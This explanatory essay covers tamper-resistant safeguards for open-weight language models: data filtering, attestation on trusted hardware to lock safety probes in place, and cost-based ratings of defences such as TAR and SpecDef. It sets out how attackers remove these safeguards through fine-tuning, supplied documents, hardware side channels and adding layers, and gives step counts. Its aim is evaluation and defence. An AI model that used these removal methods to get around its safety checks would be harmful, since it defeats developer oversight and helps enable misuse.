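Putting the relevant documents in the prompt is an easier way to supply the missing knowledge. The filtered models could use such documents, and a search tool could provide them automatically. Circuit breakers gave some protection, because they act on whatever the model is processing, regardless of its source. But no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

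Filtering must also be done before pretraining, so it cannot protect a model that already exists. It should work best when the danger depends on specialised facts that few other tasks need. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out than dangerous biology, because much of it is ordinary programming.

### Keeping the weights out of reach

An operator who hosts a model can make its add-ons compulsory, but some customers, such as hospitals with private records, want to run the model on their own machines. Encrypting the weights isn't enough to keep the add-ons in place there, because an ordinary processor has to decrypt the weights before using them, and the machine's owner can then copy them.

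Trusted hardware is meant to close this gap. Some processors have a sealed area whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read, including the operating system. Through a process called attestation, the processor proves to someone elsewhere which program the sealed area is running. For a model with a safety probe, it could work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and records a fingerprint of the approved program, a short code calculated from the whole program, including the probe. Changing any part of the program changes the fingerprint.
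2. The customer's machine loads the program into the sealed area, and the processor calculates the fingerprint itself.
3. The developer's server sends a random number. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. The server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, that the fingerprint matches the approved one, and that the random number is the one it just sent. The number stops anyone from replaying an old, valid answer.
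5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key over a connection that only the sealed area can read. The program then decrypts the weights there and starts.

If the customer deletes the probe or changes its threshold, the fingerprint no longer matches and the key never arrives. The fingerprint must cover every setting that affects the probe, or the customer could disable the probe without changing the approved code. If the system works, someone who owns the machine has no more control over the model than an attacker who can only send it prompts.

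The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data as it enters and leaves the sealed area. It is usually small when the processor spends most of its time on calculation, and larger when the program moves data often or spreads a model over several chips. Customers need suitable hardware and usually a connection to the developer's server at startup. They also lose much of the benefit of open weights, because they can inspect or fine-tune the model only if the approved program allows it.

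Attestation also shows only which program is running, not whether the program is safe. A jailbreak that fools the probe works just as well inside the sealed area, and a bug in the approved program may leak the weights. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from trusted hardware by measuring timing or power use, by disturbing the chip, or by tapping its connection to memory. A person who owns the machine can keep trying such attacks indefinitely. One success could be enough, because the attacker could publish the decrypted weights, and fixing the flaw afterward would not get them back.

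In principle, cryptography could replace the sealed area. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read, but it is far slower than ordinary computation, and someone with the key still has to decrypt the result. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) suggests hardware attestation and functional encryption, which reveals only the result of a chosen calculation, as directions for future work, but does not test either.

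### Cost as the measure

Anyone who runs a model can replace a separate module. Even when a safeguard is spread through the weights, an attacker never has to spend more to get around it than it would cost to build an equally capable model without it. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this limit when they exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of the original training cost. Safeguards can usefully be compared by how far the cost of removing them falls below this limit.

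By this measure, most existing safeguards are easy to remove. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned defended models until they answered more than 60% of WMDP's biosecurity questions correctly. The table shows the average number of steps this took at two of the learning rates they tried. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights.

| Model | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 20 | 10 |
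| Rerouting | 23 | 23 |
| TAR | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining data | Not reached after 510 | 126 |

At five seconds a step, 126 steps would take about ten minutes. *Deep Ignorance* used 10,000 steps, but its target was demanding for the model it tested. Even the unfiltered version scored only about 50% on these questions when its developers finished training it, so passing 60% probably required learning new material as well as recovering old knowledge.

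Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit for defences that work by slowing fine-tuning down. The largest safe step in training is roughly 1/L, where L measures how sharply the loss curves. Their method, SpecDef, increases L by enlarging some of the numbers that determine how strongly a layer amplifies its input. It then adds another layer to cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. Making L 10,000 times larger makes the largest safe step 10,000 times smaller, and an attacker who uses normal steps wrecks the model. With a multiplier of 10,000, this happened at every learning rate in their WMDP test on Llama-3.1-8B. SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning in the same way.

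An attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. If M is the largest amplification in a model with n layers, then adding at most (k − 1) × n layers reduces it to

M^(1/k)

With M at 1,000,000 and k at 3, it falls to 100. The defender can make M a thousand times larger with almost no extra work, but the attacker's work grows only in proportion to k. On a model with 360 million parameters, restoring normal fine-tuning required a model 4 to 10 times larger than the defended one. In one case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The proof covers methods that slow training through the size of the weights, but not methods that rely on missing knowledge or decoys.

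The cost of removing a safeguard can also be spread over many users. If removal costs $10,000 and the attacker publishes the modified model, that comes to a dollar each for 10,000 users. Fool's Gold is unusual because everyone who uses the modified model still has to check each answer, unless someone repairs the model and shares that version.

Making a safeguard modestly harder to remove can still be worthwhile. It can protect against accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning, which Qi and colleagues count as real progress. Rosati and colleagues expect that if removal took a substantial amount of training, this would deter attackers with little skill or money, though not a state that wants weapons. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating a safe. One standard rating means that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though the safe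 will eventually open. A developer could likewise state which kinds of tampering a model resists, for how long and on what hardware.

The rating should also include the effect on honest users. TAR lowers the model's general knowledge score by about ten percentage points for every user, while the attacker in Rosati and colleagues' test needed 46 to 56 more steps than with no defence. Filtering the training data makes the attacker do more work and had no measured effect on unrelated abilities, so it is the better choice for a developer who is about to train a new model.
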